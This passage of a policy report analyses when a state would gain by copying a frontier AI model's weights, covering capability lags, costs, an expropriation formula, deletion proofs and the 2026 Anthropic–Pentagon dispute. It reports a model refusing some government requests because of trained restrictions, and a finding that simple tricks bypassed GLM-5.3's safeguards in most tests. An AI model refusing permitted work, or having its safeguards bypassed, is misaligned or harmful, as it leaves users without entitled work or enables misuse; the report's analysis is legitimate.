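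The lag is six to seven months for cyber work and four months for general work, but most of this difference may come from how Epoch AI treats ties. The cyber figure appears to compare raw scores, and on raw scores the general lag was six months.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up.

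The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that institute's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), published a chart of general ability on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 per cent. CAISI stresses how much better the leading model is, while AISI stresses how long the other will take to reach the same level. Both can be right, because a lag of a few months means a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply, as they did at cyber work in April 2026.

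Much of that jump came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company called the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The head start lasted about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build such exploits and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

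Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of a competitor's free model, and Epoch AI scores Mythos Preview five points higher than GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own results, repeated in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, help explain the gap. GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on a test of finding vulnerabilities, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. On a test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0. A copy of a closed model could therefore lose its advantage in defence, where most of the work is finding flaws, sooner than its advantage in attack.

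An attack can stop being useful much sooner than the model that produced it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, then built working attacks on six recent versions at about $1,000 each. Each attack would stop working on a user's computer once the update arrived. A state that uses a copied model this way must keep finding new flaws, and it competes with everyone else who can run an equally good model.

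### Falling prices

A copy can also lose value because other models do the same work more cheaply. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models, at the developers' advertised prices, on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, released five months later, cost $0.28, or almost 98 per cent less.

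A state with its own copy of Opus 4.5 would save less than a paying customer by switching to DeepSeek's model, because it would already be paying only for chips and electricity, not for Anthropic's profit. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40 per cent in late 2025. If that margin applied here, running Opus 4.5 would still cost about $7.50 per task, or 27 times DeepSeek's price. A sensible government would then switch to the free model for these tasks, even though its copy of Opus 4.5 worked as well as ever. It might keep the copy for the harder tasks that DeepSeek's model fails.

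Cheaper models help adversaries too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If a state needs its copy to do something an enemy can't, it has to consider that even an enemy with very modest equipment could soon have a comparable model.

### A copy taken in December 2026

Suppose a state copies Claude Fable 5.2 on 5 December 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and the lags are counted from that date, so 26 days of each lag have already passed.

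If the lag is four months, Epoch AI's average, a free model will be roughly as good at general work by 9 March 2027, three months after the state took its copy. The six-month lag, which requires the free model to score higher, gives a date of 9 May. If Fable 5.2 goes unmatched for as long as GPT-5 did, the date will be in July. A match could also come in mid-January, if a free model repeats the 64-day lag that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had at its release.

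Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months implies that the copy would be matched in cyber work between 9 May and 9 June, five to six months after the weights were copied. The shortest lag AISI measured, four months, would move this to March. An adversary with its own frontier model could match the copy at once, and one that buys from American companies might already have access to Fable 5.2.

These dates assume that the state's best alternative is a free model, but a government on good terms with the other American companies has better options. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record on Epoch AI's index, with 169 points against 174 for Fable 5.2. Five points is about four months of progress at the average rate, so a government that could buy GPT-6 Astra would gain fairly little from the copy even on the first day, and nothing once OpenAI had caught up. The copy is worth the most to a state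 that no leading company will supply.

The lags also show only when the edge reaches zero, not how fast its value shrinks before then. The formal model in the next section represents that decline as a yearly depreciation rate. Index points don't measure value in dollars, and the last few points of a lead may be worth more to a military hacker than to a tax office.

### Reasons a copy might last longer

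Test scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI points to evidence that these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Its researchers saw something similar when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with that. If open-weight models are worse free substitutes than their scores suggest, a copied closed model keeps its advantage over them for longer.

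Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built a business with more than $65 billion in annual revenue. They warn against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, because tests become outdated. Two models can score equally on an old test because both solve nearly everything on it, while a user with harder problems still sees a large difference.

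Epoch AI notes that the measured gap between open and closed models is too small because companies also have models they have not released. The date on which a free model catches up with Fable 5.2 depends only on Fable 5.2 and the free models, so unreleased models do not change it. But if the state copies an unreleased model that the company would have held back for another three months, the state's advantage lasts three months longer. Unreleased models also mean that a state with a copy of the best public model is further behind the company than it can see.

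The loyalty of business customers, which Sevilla and colleagues mention, is weak evidence of how well a copied model keeps its value without updates. A bank that has built its software around Claude may stay with Anthropic after a competitor takes the lead, which protects Anthropic's revenue. But the bank will usually move to the next Claude when it comes out, so it is loyal to the supplier rather than to one set of weights.

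Military users might have better reasons to keep an old model. They may have spent months testing it, trained their staff on it and connected it to other systems, and a newer model could fail in unfamiliar ways. AISI lists as a benefit of open-weight models that no provider can change or withdraw them, and this is also true of a state's own copy. The six months that federal agencies got to phase out Anthropic's services suggest that replacing a model takes much longer than downloading one.

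The enthusiasm for o3 at Los Alamos shows that a model can be very useful after it is no longer a leading commercial model. By April 2026, when the laboratory still had hopes for o3, the best closed model was almost 15 points ahead of it on Epoch AI's index, and the best free one was about four points ahead. This enthusiasm does not show that scientists there preferred a proven model, because they may have had nothing newer on the classified network to compare it with.

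## When would a state gain by taking a copy?

A state that takes a copy of a model no longer has to pay for it or obey the company's conditions, but it may lose access to later models. The formula below, which is original to this report, compares the gain with the risk. It uses round numbers for illustration and does not estimate any real state's position.

### A simple model

Suppose a state buys access to the best available model every year. Let *a* be how much more the model is worth to the state each year than the best alternative it could use. Let *p* be the yearly burden of dealing with the company, which includes the price and whatever the state loses by accepting the company's conditions. If *a* is 100 and *p* is 30, the state gains 70 a year.

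The state values later benefits less than immediate ones. If it discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/*r* today, or 10 if the rate is 10 per cent. Cooperating with the company is therefore worth (*a* − *p*)/*r*.

If the state takes a copy and never gets another model, the copy's edge shrinks at the depreciation rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). Depreciation and discounting both reduce the value of later years, so the two rates add up, and the copy is worth *a*/(*r* + λ). But the company may not manage to cut the state off, or a competitor may step in. Let *q* be the withholding probability, the chance that the state really does lose access to later frontier models from every supplier. Otherwise, the state goes on getting each new model without the burden *p*, which is worth *a*/*r*. Taking the copy also has a one-off cost *C*, for things like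 lawyers, installation and political trouble. Altogether, taking is worth:

*qa*/(*r* + λ) + (1 − *q*)*a*/*r* − *C*

The state gains by taking if this is more than (*a* − *p*)/*r*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *rC* + *qa*λ/(*r* + λ)

The right-hand side is the most the company can impose, in money and conditions together, before the state does better by taking a copy.

The table gives the threshold when *a* is 100, *r* is 0.10 and *C* is zero. The half-life is the time a copy takes to lose half its edge. A half-life of six months, which means λ is about 1.39, is roughly in line with the lags of four to eight months between closed and free models. The ten-year half-life represents an asset that ages slowly, like mining equipment.

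| Half-life of the copy's edge | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9 | 47 | 93 |
| Two years | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Ten years | 4 | 20 | 41 |

With a burden of 30 and a half-life of six months, cooperation is worth 700 to the state. Taking a copy is worth 67 if the state is then cut off from later models, and 1,000 if it gets free access to all of them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, taking the copy is worth about 534 on average, so the state should keep paying. If the chance of a cut-off is only one in ten, the average rises to about 907, and the state should take the copy.

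If the state is certain to lose access, fast depreciation protects the company well. The company can impose a burden of 93 out of 100, compared with 41 if the asset ages slowly. But if *q*, the probability that the state loses access, is only 0.1, the company can impose a burden of just 9, even with fast depreciation. Leaving *C* aside, the threshold can never be higher than *q* times *a*, however fast models improve. Depreciation therefore protects the company only to the extent that the company is likely to succeed in withholding access.

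The threshold depends little on the exact rate or shape of the decline. Halving the half-life to three months raises the middle figure in the top row from 47 to 48, and if the edge instead fell in a straight line to zero over six months, the figure would be 49. Halving *q*, by contrast, lowers it to 23.

### A state in a crisis

A state at war may care much more about the next few months than about the next decade, so a model's rapid obsolescence would matter less to it. Suppose that *r* is 2, so that a benefit six months away counts for only 37 per cent of the same benefit today. With a six-month half-life and *q* at 0.5, the threshold falls from 47 to 20. A ten-year half-life at the ordinary discount rate gives the same threshold, because the threshold depends on λ and *r* only through their ratio.

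The upfront cost also matters more in a crisis, since the formula multiplies it by *r*. A one-off cost of 10 adds 1 to the ordinary threshold but 20 to the crisis threshold. If *C* is above about 14, the crisis makes the state less willing to take a copy than in normal times. Seven weeks without a working model would be a loss of that size, so a state whose engineers would need two months to get the copy running might do better to accept the company's terms.

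Losses that come later hardly matter to such a state. If a court will order it to pay 100 in compensation in two years, that is equivalent to paying 82 today at the ordinary discount rate, but less than 2 at the crisis rate. A company that relies on suing afterwards therefore has little leverage over a desperate government.

### One model or every later one?

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, imagines how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon might have escalated. The scenario begins with the government forcing the company to let it use an existing model on the government's terms. jhallard calls this victory "a depreciating asset" because other closed models overtake the model within three months, and within a year capable hobbyists may be running something better at home.

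The government therefore returns and gets the latest model, but this one refuses some military and surveillance work because of how the company trained it. The government demands a version without the refusals, and after a legal fight it forces the company to make one. The work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, investors lose confidence, and the government rescues the company in return for seats on its board. The government now controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

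The first step of this story shows that the formula generously assumes a single taking settles the matter for good, with the state either losing access for ever or getting every later model on its own terms. If instead each model led for four months and the state had to take each one separately, with a 10 per cent risk of a permanent cut-off every time, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of still having access after nine takings in three years. The threshold would rise from 9 to 72. It would also be 72 if the state took just one copy and then returned to the old terms, since it would be risking all its later access to save four months' burden.

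A low withholding probability is therefore much more dangerous to the company if the first taking sets a precedent. A law requiring companies to deposit the weights of every new model would set one, but a threat that the president had to repeat for each release would not. A crisis makes taking even a single copy attractive, because the state then cares little about what it might lose later. With *r* at 2, the threshold for taking one copy falls from 72 to about 8.

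The later steps of jhallard's story also suggest that coercion may make the next models worse. Suppose the first taking does settle the terms, but the company's later models then have an edge of only 80 instead of 100. With *q* at 0.1, the threshold rises from 9 to 27. The state would then gain by taking a copy only if it found the company's terms quite onerous.

Any estimate of how much worse the models would get is a guess. The post calls the story a thought experiment with invented specifics, and nobody has seen how a frontier company's staff would react to such pressure over several years. If the best researchers moved to a competitor, the government might be able to buy that company's models instead. The damage would be smaller if companies depended less on particular researchers, which jhallard expects to happen as AI takes over more of the research.

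### Secret copies

An AI company might not notice that the government has copied its weights, whereas a mining company could hardly miss the seizure of its mine. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) recounts a story about sailors who tied their bags with a "thief knot", which looks almost exactly like the common reef knot. A thief would retie the bag with a reef knot, and the owner would see that someone had opened it. Copying an ordinary computer file leaves no such sign in the file, because it doesn't change the file.

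The company can monitor its own computers, so a spy who breaks into them may leave traces in the access records. The company is much less likely to notice if a government duplicates a copy it lawfully holds on its own classified network. The government may also avoid the expensive parts of *C*, since the chips and inference code are already in place.

A company can't retaliate for something it doesn't know about, so secrecy lowers *q*. If the company has a one-in-five chance of finding out, and a one-in-two chance of making a cut-off work once it does, *q* is 0.1. But to keep the secret, the state has to go on behaving like an ordinary customer and paying, so a secret copy frees it only from the company's conditions. Suppose the price is 20 a year and the state can secretly copy every later model as well. With *q* at 0.1 and a six-month half-life, copying is worthwhile if avoiding the conditions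 is worth more than about 7 a year to the state.

So a secret copy is useless to a government that only wants to save money. It is most useful in a dispute over conditions of use, like the one over Claude. Even then, the government would have to hide the forbidden use. A small team of analysts might manage that for years, but an army that used the copy in thousands of offices probably could not.

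### Why a state cannot prove that it deleted its copy

A state cannot hand back weights as it could a mine, because it cannot prove that it kept no copy. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can prove the deletion of ordinary digital data, since the holder could have copied it any number of times.

*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions a limited exception. Proofs of erasure can work if the holder has a known, limited amount of memory. The other side can then fill that memory with random data, leaving no room for the old file, and ask for the data back to check that it was stored. This might work for a small device, but a government can always buy more storage.

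Quantum physics could make proof of deletion possible in principle, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe a scheme in which the owner stores a message in quantum form, with "trap bits" hidden at random positions. To prove deletion, the holder measures everything in a way that destroys the message but gives the right values for the traps. A holder who had already read much of the message would have disturbed many traps and would almost certainly fail the test, but one who had read only a few bits might pass.

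Chung and colleagues show how to do this with little more than one quantum bit per bit of a long message, where comparable earlier schemes needed many. A file the size of Kimi K3 would still take more than 12 trillion quantum bits. A more basic problem is that the chips that run today's models need the weights as ordinary numbers, which the holder can copy.

A hidden copy matters less as it ages. If its edge has a six-month half-life, about 6 per cent remains after two years. By then, the company could resume supplying the state without worrying much about whether the state had deleted the file. Waiting also helps if the company is more worried about a leak than about the state's own use of the copy, because the leaked model would be old.

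Even a state that has never made a secret copy can't prove it hasn't, so a suspicious company might refuse to supply it anyway. That risk makes cooperation worth less to the state, so it has less to lose by taking a copy.

### Economic models of expropriation

Economists have studied similar choices about foreign investment. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) distinguishes a foreign investor's capital, which the host country can seize, from the investor's managers, who can leave. Suppose a factory produces 100 a year with its foreign managers and 60 without them. If the country seizes the factory, the managers leave and the country gets 60 a year. Investors can prevent a seizure by making sure the country receives at least 60 a year without one.

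In their basic model, investors foresee when a country would gain from seizure and invest too little to make it worthwhile. The threat therefore does damage by reducing investment, even though no seizure happens. A higher penalty for seizure can benefit the country, because competing investors will then bring in more capital. If there is only one possible investor, a higher penalty hurts the country, because the investor can then offer it less to prevent a seizure. A state with a single suitable AI supplier is closer to the single-investor case.

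Eaton and Gersovitz assume that the country cannot replace the foreign managers and needs them to get the most out of the factory. But a copied model works without the researchers who trained it. In the example, the state would get the full 100 at first, and the company could not prevent a seizure by threatening to withdraw its staff. It could withhold only future models, which this single-period analysis leaves out.

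*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) models a company and a host country whose relationship can continue indefinitely. In each period, the company decides how much to invest, and the country sees the output and either takes its agreed share or keeps everything. If it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. The country will therefore honor the agreement only if its share today, plus the discounted value of what it expects to receive later, is at least as large as today's whole output.

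Thomas and Worrall prove that under the best contract for the company, investment starts too low and then rises or stays the same. If the country is indifferent to risk, the company pays it nothing until investment is about to reach its highest level, because the promise of later payments gives the country a reason to keep to the contract. In one of their examples, investment can reach the efficient level only if the country values income in the next period at least two-thirds as much as income now. The published version (1994) presents the company's declining future returns as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

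Their basic model assumes that capital wears out completely after one period, which fits weights better than mines. When they let capital last longer, a country that seizes it also keeps whatever is left, which makes seizure more tempting. A low λ has the same effect in the formula above.

But Thomas and Worrall assume that the country can't run the project by itself and that the company will certainly stay away after a seizure, so *q* is 1. They acknowledge that the company might not carry out this threat, because both sides could gain from a new deal. In another of their examples, investment reaches the efficient level only if the country values the next period's income at 50 per cent or more of today's. If both sides expect to renegotiate, the minimum rises to 71 per cent.

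An AI company has an even stronger reason than a mining company to make a new deal. A mining company that refuses saves the cost of the next mine, but an AI company will train its next model for its other customers anyway, so refusing to sell it to one state saves almost nothing and loses the revenue from that sale.

Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, adds the possibility that the government can run the project itself, but less well than the company. The better the government's own technology, the less it fears losing the company, and above a certain level of technology the company won't invest at all. In one of Opp's examples, the government values next year's income at 75 per cent of this year's. Opp's formula for that level then implies that the company will invest only if the government could earn less than about 51 per cent of the company's best profit on its own. In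 the published version, Opp (2012) says that the company's technological edge creates "endogenous property rights", which protect the company even where the courts do not. Bolivia's government, for instance, had to abandon its announced takeover of the gas sector in 2006 because it lacked the expertise.

A government that copies weights starts with the company's best model rather than its own technology, and falls behind only as newer models appear. If the company cuts it off, a copy with a six-month half-life is worth about 7 per cent as much as uninterrupted free supply, compared with 59 per cent for a copy with a ten-year half-life. By Opp's reasoning, the shorter half-life would protect the company well. But in the crisis case, where the discount rate *r* is 2, the six-month copy is also worth 59 per cent.

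Opp also treats impatience as a cause of expropriation. A government that may soon lose power cares less about the future, and seizures have mostly followed changes of regime. But the model does not cover secret copies, because in it all parties can see each other's past actions.

Opp also considers whether other companies would help punish the government. If the government seizes one company's project and leaves a second company alone, the second still has a profitable business in the country, and the first can't punish it for staying. Companies with the same owner can more easily threaten to leave together. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic, so a state that took Claude might expect them to keep selling to it.

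### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one depreciation rate for everything a state does with a model, but a model may lose value faster for some uses than for others. Los Alamos still had uses for o3 long after better models had appeared, while a team that breaks into well-defended networks may need a new model every few months. jhallard similarly distinguishes military work that needs reliability from work, such as cyberwarfare, that needs the best model available. A state that mostly wants help with work that doesn't need the newest model loses less when the company withholds later ones.

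The edge *a* also stays constant, although access to the latest model may become more valuable every year. If it does, the state has more to lose from a cut-off. Even then, the threshold can't rise above *q* times *a* as long as the burden grows at the same rate and *C* is zero.

A company's retaliation may also remove the state's last reason to restrain itself. Thomas and Worrall give the example of Sri Lanka, which nationalised the petrol distribution businesses of American oil companies in 1962. The United States suspended its aid the following year. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing businesses, since it had no more aid to lose. Similarly, a state that every AI company has cut off might try to steal all their models.

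Finally, the formula treats *p* as fixed, but the company can change its terms. If it knew the threshold, it could ask for slightly less, and the state would never take a copy, though the threat would still have lowered the price. But neither side knows *q*, and the company has to set its terms before it learns how much the state will want the model. Eaton and Gersovitz find that seizures can happen when this sort of uncertainty remains after the investment. A company that is too confident in its power to withhold may therefore insist on terms that make taking a copy worthwhile for the state.

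## Can a company credibly withhold its next model?

A company can deter a state from taking a copy of its model only if the state expects to lose later models as a result. The closest thing to a test is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to sell Claude for two uses, and the Pentagon moved to other suppliers.

### What the threat needs

The state has to believe the next model will be clearly better than anything it could buy elsewhere. Suppose the leading company's models are worth 100 a year more to a state than free models, and a rival's are worth 80 more. The rival charges 20 and sets no conditions, so the state would gain 60 a year by buying from it. The leading company's price and the burden of its conditions can then total at most 40, or the state would do better with the rival. If the leading company also charges 20, the burden of its conditions can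 be at most 20.

The company must also be free to refuse. The president can use the Defense Production Act's allocation power only after finding that a product is scarce and hard to replace. That finding is hard to justify when three companies sell similar models and much easier when one is far ahead. So a large lead means that withholding harms the state more, but it also strengthens the state's legal case for compelling supply.

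Credibility also depends on what withholding a model would cost the company. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the $65 billion in annual revenue the company later reached. Anthropic could easily do without the contract, but retaliation was a much bigger threat. The company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

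Even a company that can afford to refuse needs a reason to give up the extra sales. Anthropic had one when it refused to drop its conditions. It told the Pentagon that removing them would undermine the company's founding purpose, and giving in would have damaged its credibility with its own staff. A company whose weights a government had copied would need a similar reason to keep refusing after its initial anger passed.

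### The ultimatum and the ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for ordinary staff. It asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February 2026 a senior official said the government might end the partnership but would first need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

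Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and Trump announced the ban the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline.

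Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that agencies that depended on Claude had six months to phase it out, and that the president threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

Anthropic did not intend to withdraw first. On 5 March, the day after the company received formal notice of the designation, Amodei renewed his offer to keep supplying the military during the transition, at nominal cost and with support from Anthropic's engineers.

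This gave away a strong bargaining position, since the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran and had no replacement ready. Amodei said he did it because soldiers should not lose important tools in the middle of combat. The company also had legal reasons, since the Pentagon was justifying the designation by claiming that Anthropic might fail the military during an operation, and a sudden withdrawal would have confirmed that claim.

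The two sides kept talking after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". They did not reach an agreement, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Replacing Claude

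The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir, a defence software company, had also used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them.

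Many users did not want to switch from Claude. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, staff and contractors said they considered it better than the alternatives. Some were deliberately slow to replace it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. One official described colleagues going back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had been doing. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American quoted an expert who said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

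The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Anthropic's tools. By May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI on its classified networks with SpaceX (whose AI division makes the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, MeriTalk reported. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The 180 days had run out on 1 September, so the Pentagon missed its deadline by only a few weeks.

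It is harder to tell how much the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a motive to play down the loss. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, and those limits would have applied to Claude too.

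Depreciation also made it easier for the Pentagon to give up Claude. By late April the Pentagon was no longer receiving the latest updates, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. At the average rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a frontier model from February would have been about 8 points behind the frontier by the end of September, roughly as far behind as open-weight models were earlier in the year. The version of Claude that the Pentagon finally gave up may therefore have been little better than a free model.

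### Mythos Preview and the return of the government

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic espionage agency within the Pentagon, began using the model, as did NASA.

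The White House had considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from the government entirely, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. On 17 April the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Amodei, and both sides called the discussion productive. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new models, including Mythos. One source told Axios that the aim was to "save face and bring em back in".

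Hegseth remained hostile to Anthropic, telling Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. But Business Today, citing Reuters, reported that in May the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and repair flaws in government software while still removing Anthropic's other products. Michael said at a conference that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor" to the department and that cyber models belonged in a different category. At the same event, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a long conflict with the company could become a serious liability for national security.

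### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

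Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no back door into the military's copies. Like Amodei, Lin noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, and her earlier injunction had not required it to keep using Claude.

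On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude was a risk to its information systems (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

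Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, where Katsas and Rao questioned whether judges could second-guess it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

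The two rulings leave a company with some protection against the broadest forms of retaliation. Lin struck down the order that hurt Anthropic most, which would have stopped every military contractor from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. The surviving designation bars both the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in military systems. A company that had already decided to withhold its models from the military would lose little from such a designation beyond sales to contractors. But neither ruling would help a company make the Pentagon accept its conditions, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

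### Did Mythos give Anthropic its leverage back?

Axios, which describes Anthropic's most advanced models as "too powerful to ignore", gives roughly this account of events: the government drove Anthropic out in February, saw a much better model in April and had to invite the company back. There is good evidence for part of this. Agencies that had removed Claude within days of the president's order wanted Mythos, and the White House began looking for a way to end a fight it had joined.

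Anthropic offered Mythos to the government instead of threatening to withhold it. The company also briefed officials before other outsiders had access and spent its own money on securing critical software. The government never had to choose between accepting Anthropic's conditions and going without Mythos, so its interest in the model does not show that it would have accepted them.

The planned use also avoided the original dispute. Finding and repairing software flaws involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could use Mythos for this without conceding anything on either issue, and Michael could call cyber defence a separate matter without contradicting himself. The Pentagon did not change its position on those issues. It continued to remove Claude and defended the designation in court until it won. In June the government even used export controls against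 Anthropic's newest models.

The timing also weakens the case for Mythos. Lin's injunction suspended the president's ban 12 days before Anthropic announced the model, so civilian agencies had a legal reason to start using Anthropic's products again whatever the company released. The White House was also dealing with agencies that had never quarreled with the company. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, told Axios that other agencies look for exceptions when they don't want to be bound by one department's failed negotiation.

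Mythos probably made the White House friendlier, since officials were discussing that model by name and had previously shown little interest in a settlement. This kind of influence depends on the company being willing to supply the model. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos, the government would have gone without such a model for only a short time. OpenAI announced a competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, and Michael called Mythos "the first of many". Months of negotiation had already failed to settle the two conditions, so a lead of about a month would have given Anthropic little time to win them. Withholding Mythos would also have left flaws unrepaired in software that Anthropic's customers use.

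### How rival suppliers lower *q*

For *q* to be high, every supplier must be likely to refuse the state. Four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) sell leading models that the Pentagon might use. If Anthropic were certain to refuse and each of the others independently had an even chance of also refusing, all four would refuse only one time in eight. With a six-month half-life and the other assumptions used earlier, the most a company could impose on the state would then fall from 93 to about 12. It would reach 48 only if each of the other three were 80 per cent likely to refuse.

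OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes on classified networks, although they maintain that their agreements respect the same two limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, and later apologised for the message's tone. If OpenAI and Google are right about their contracts, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to how Anthropic wrote them, but if Amodei was right, it bought similar models without the limits.

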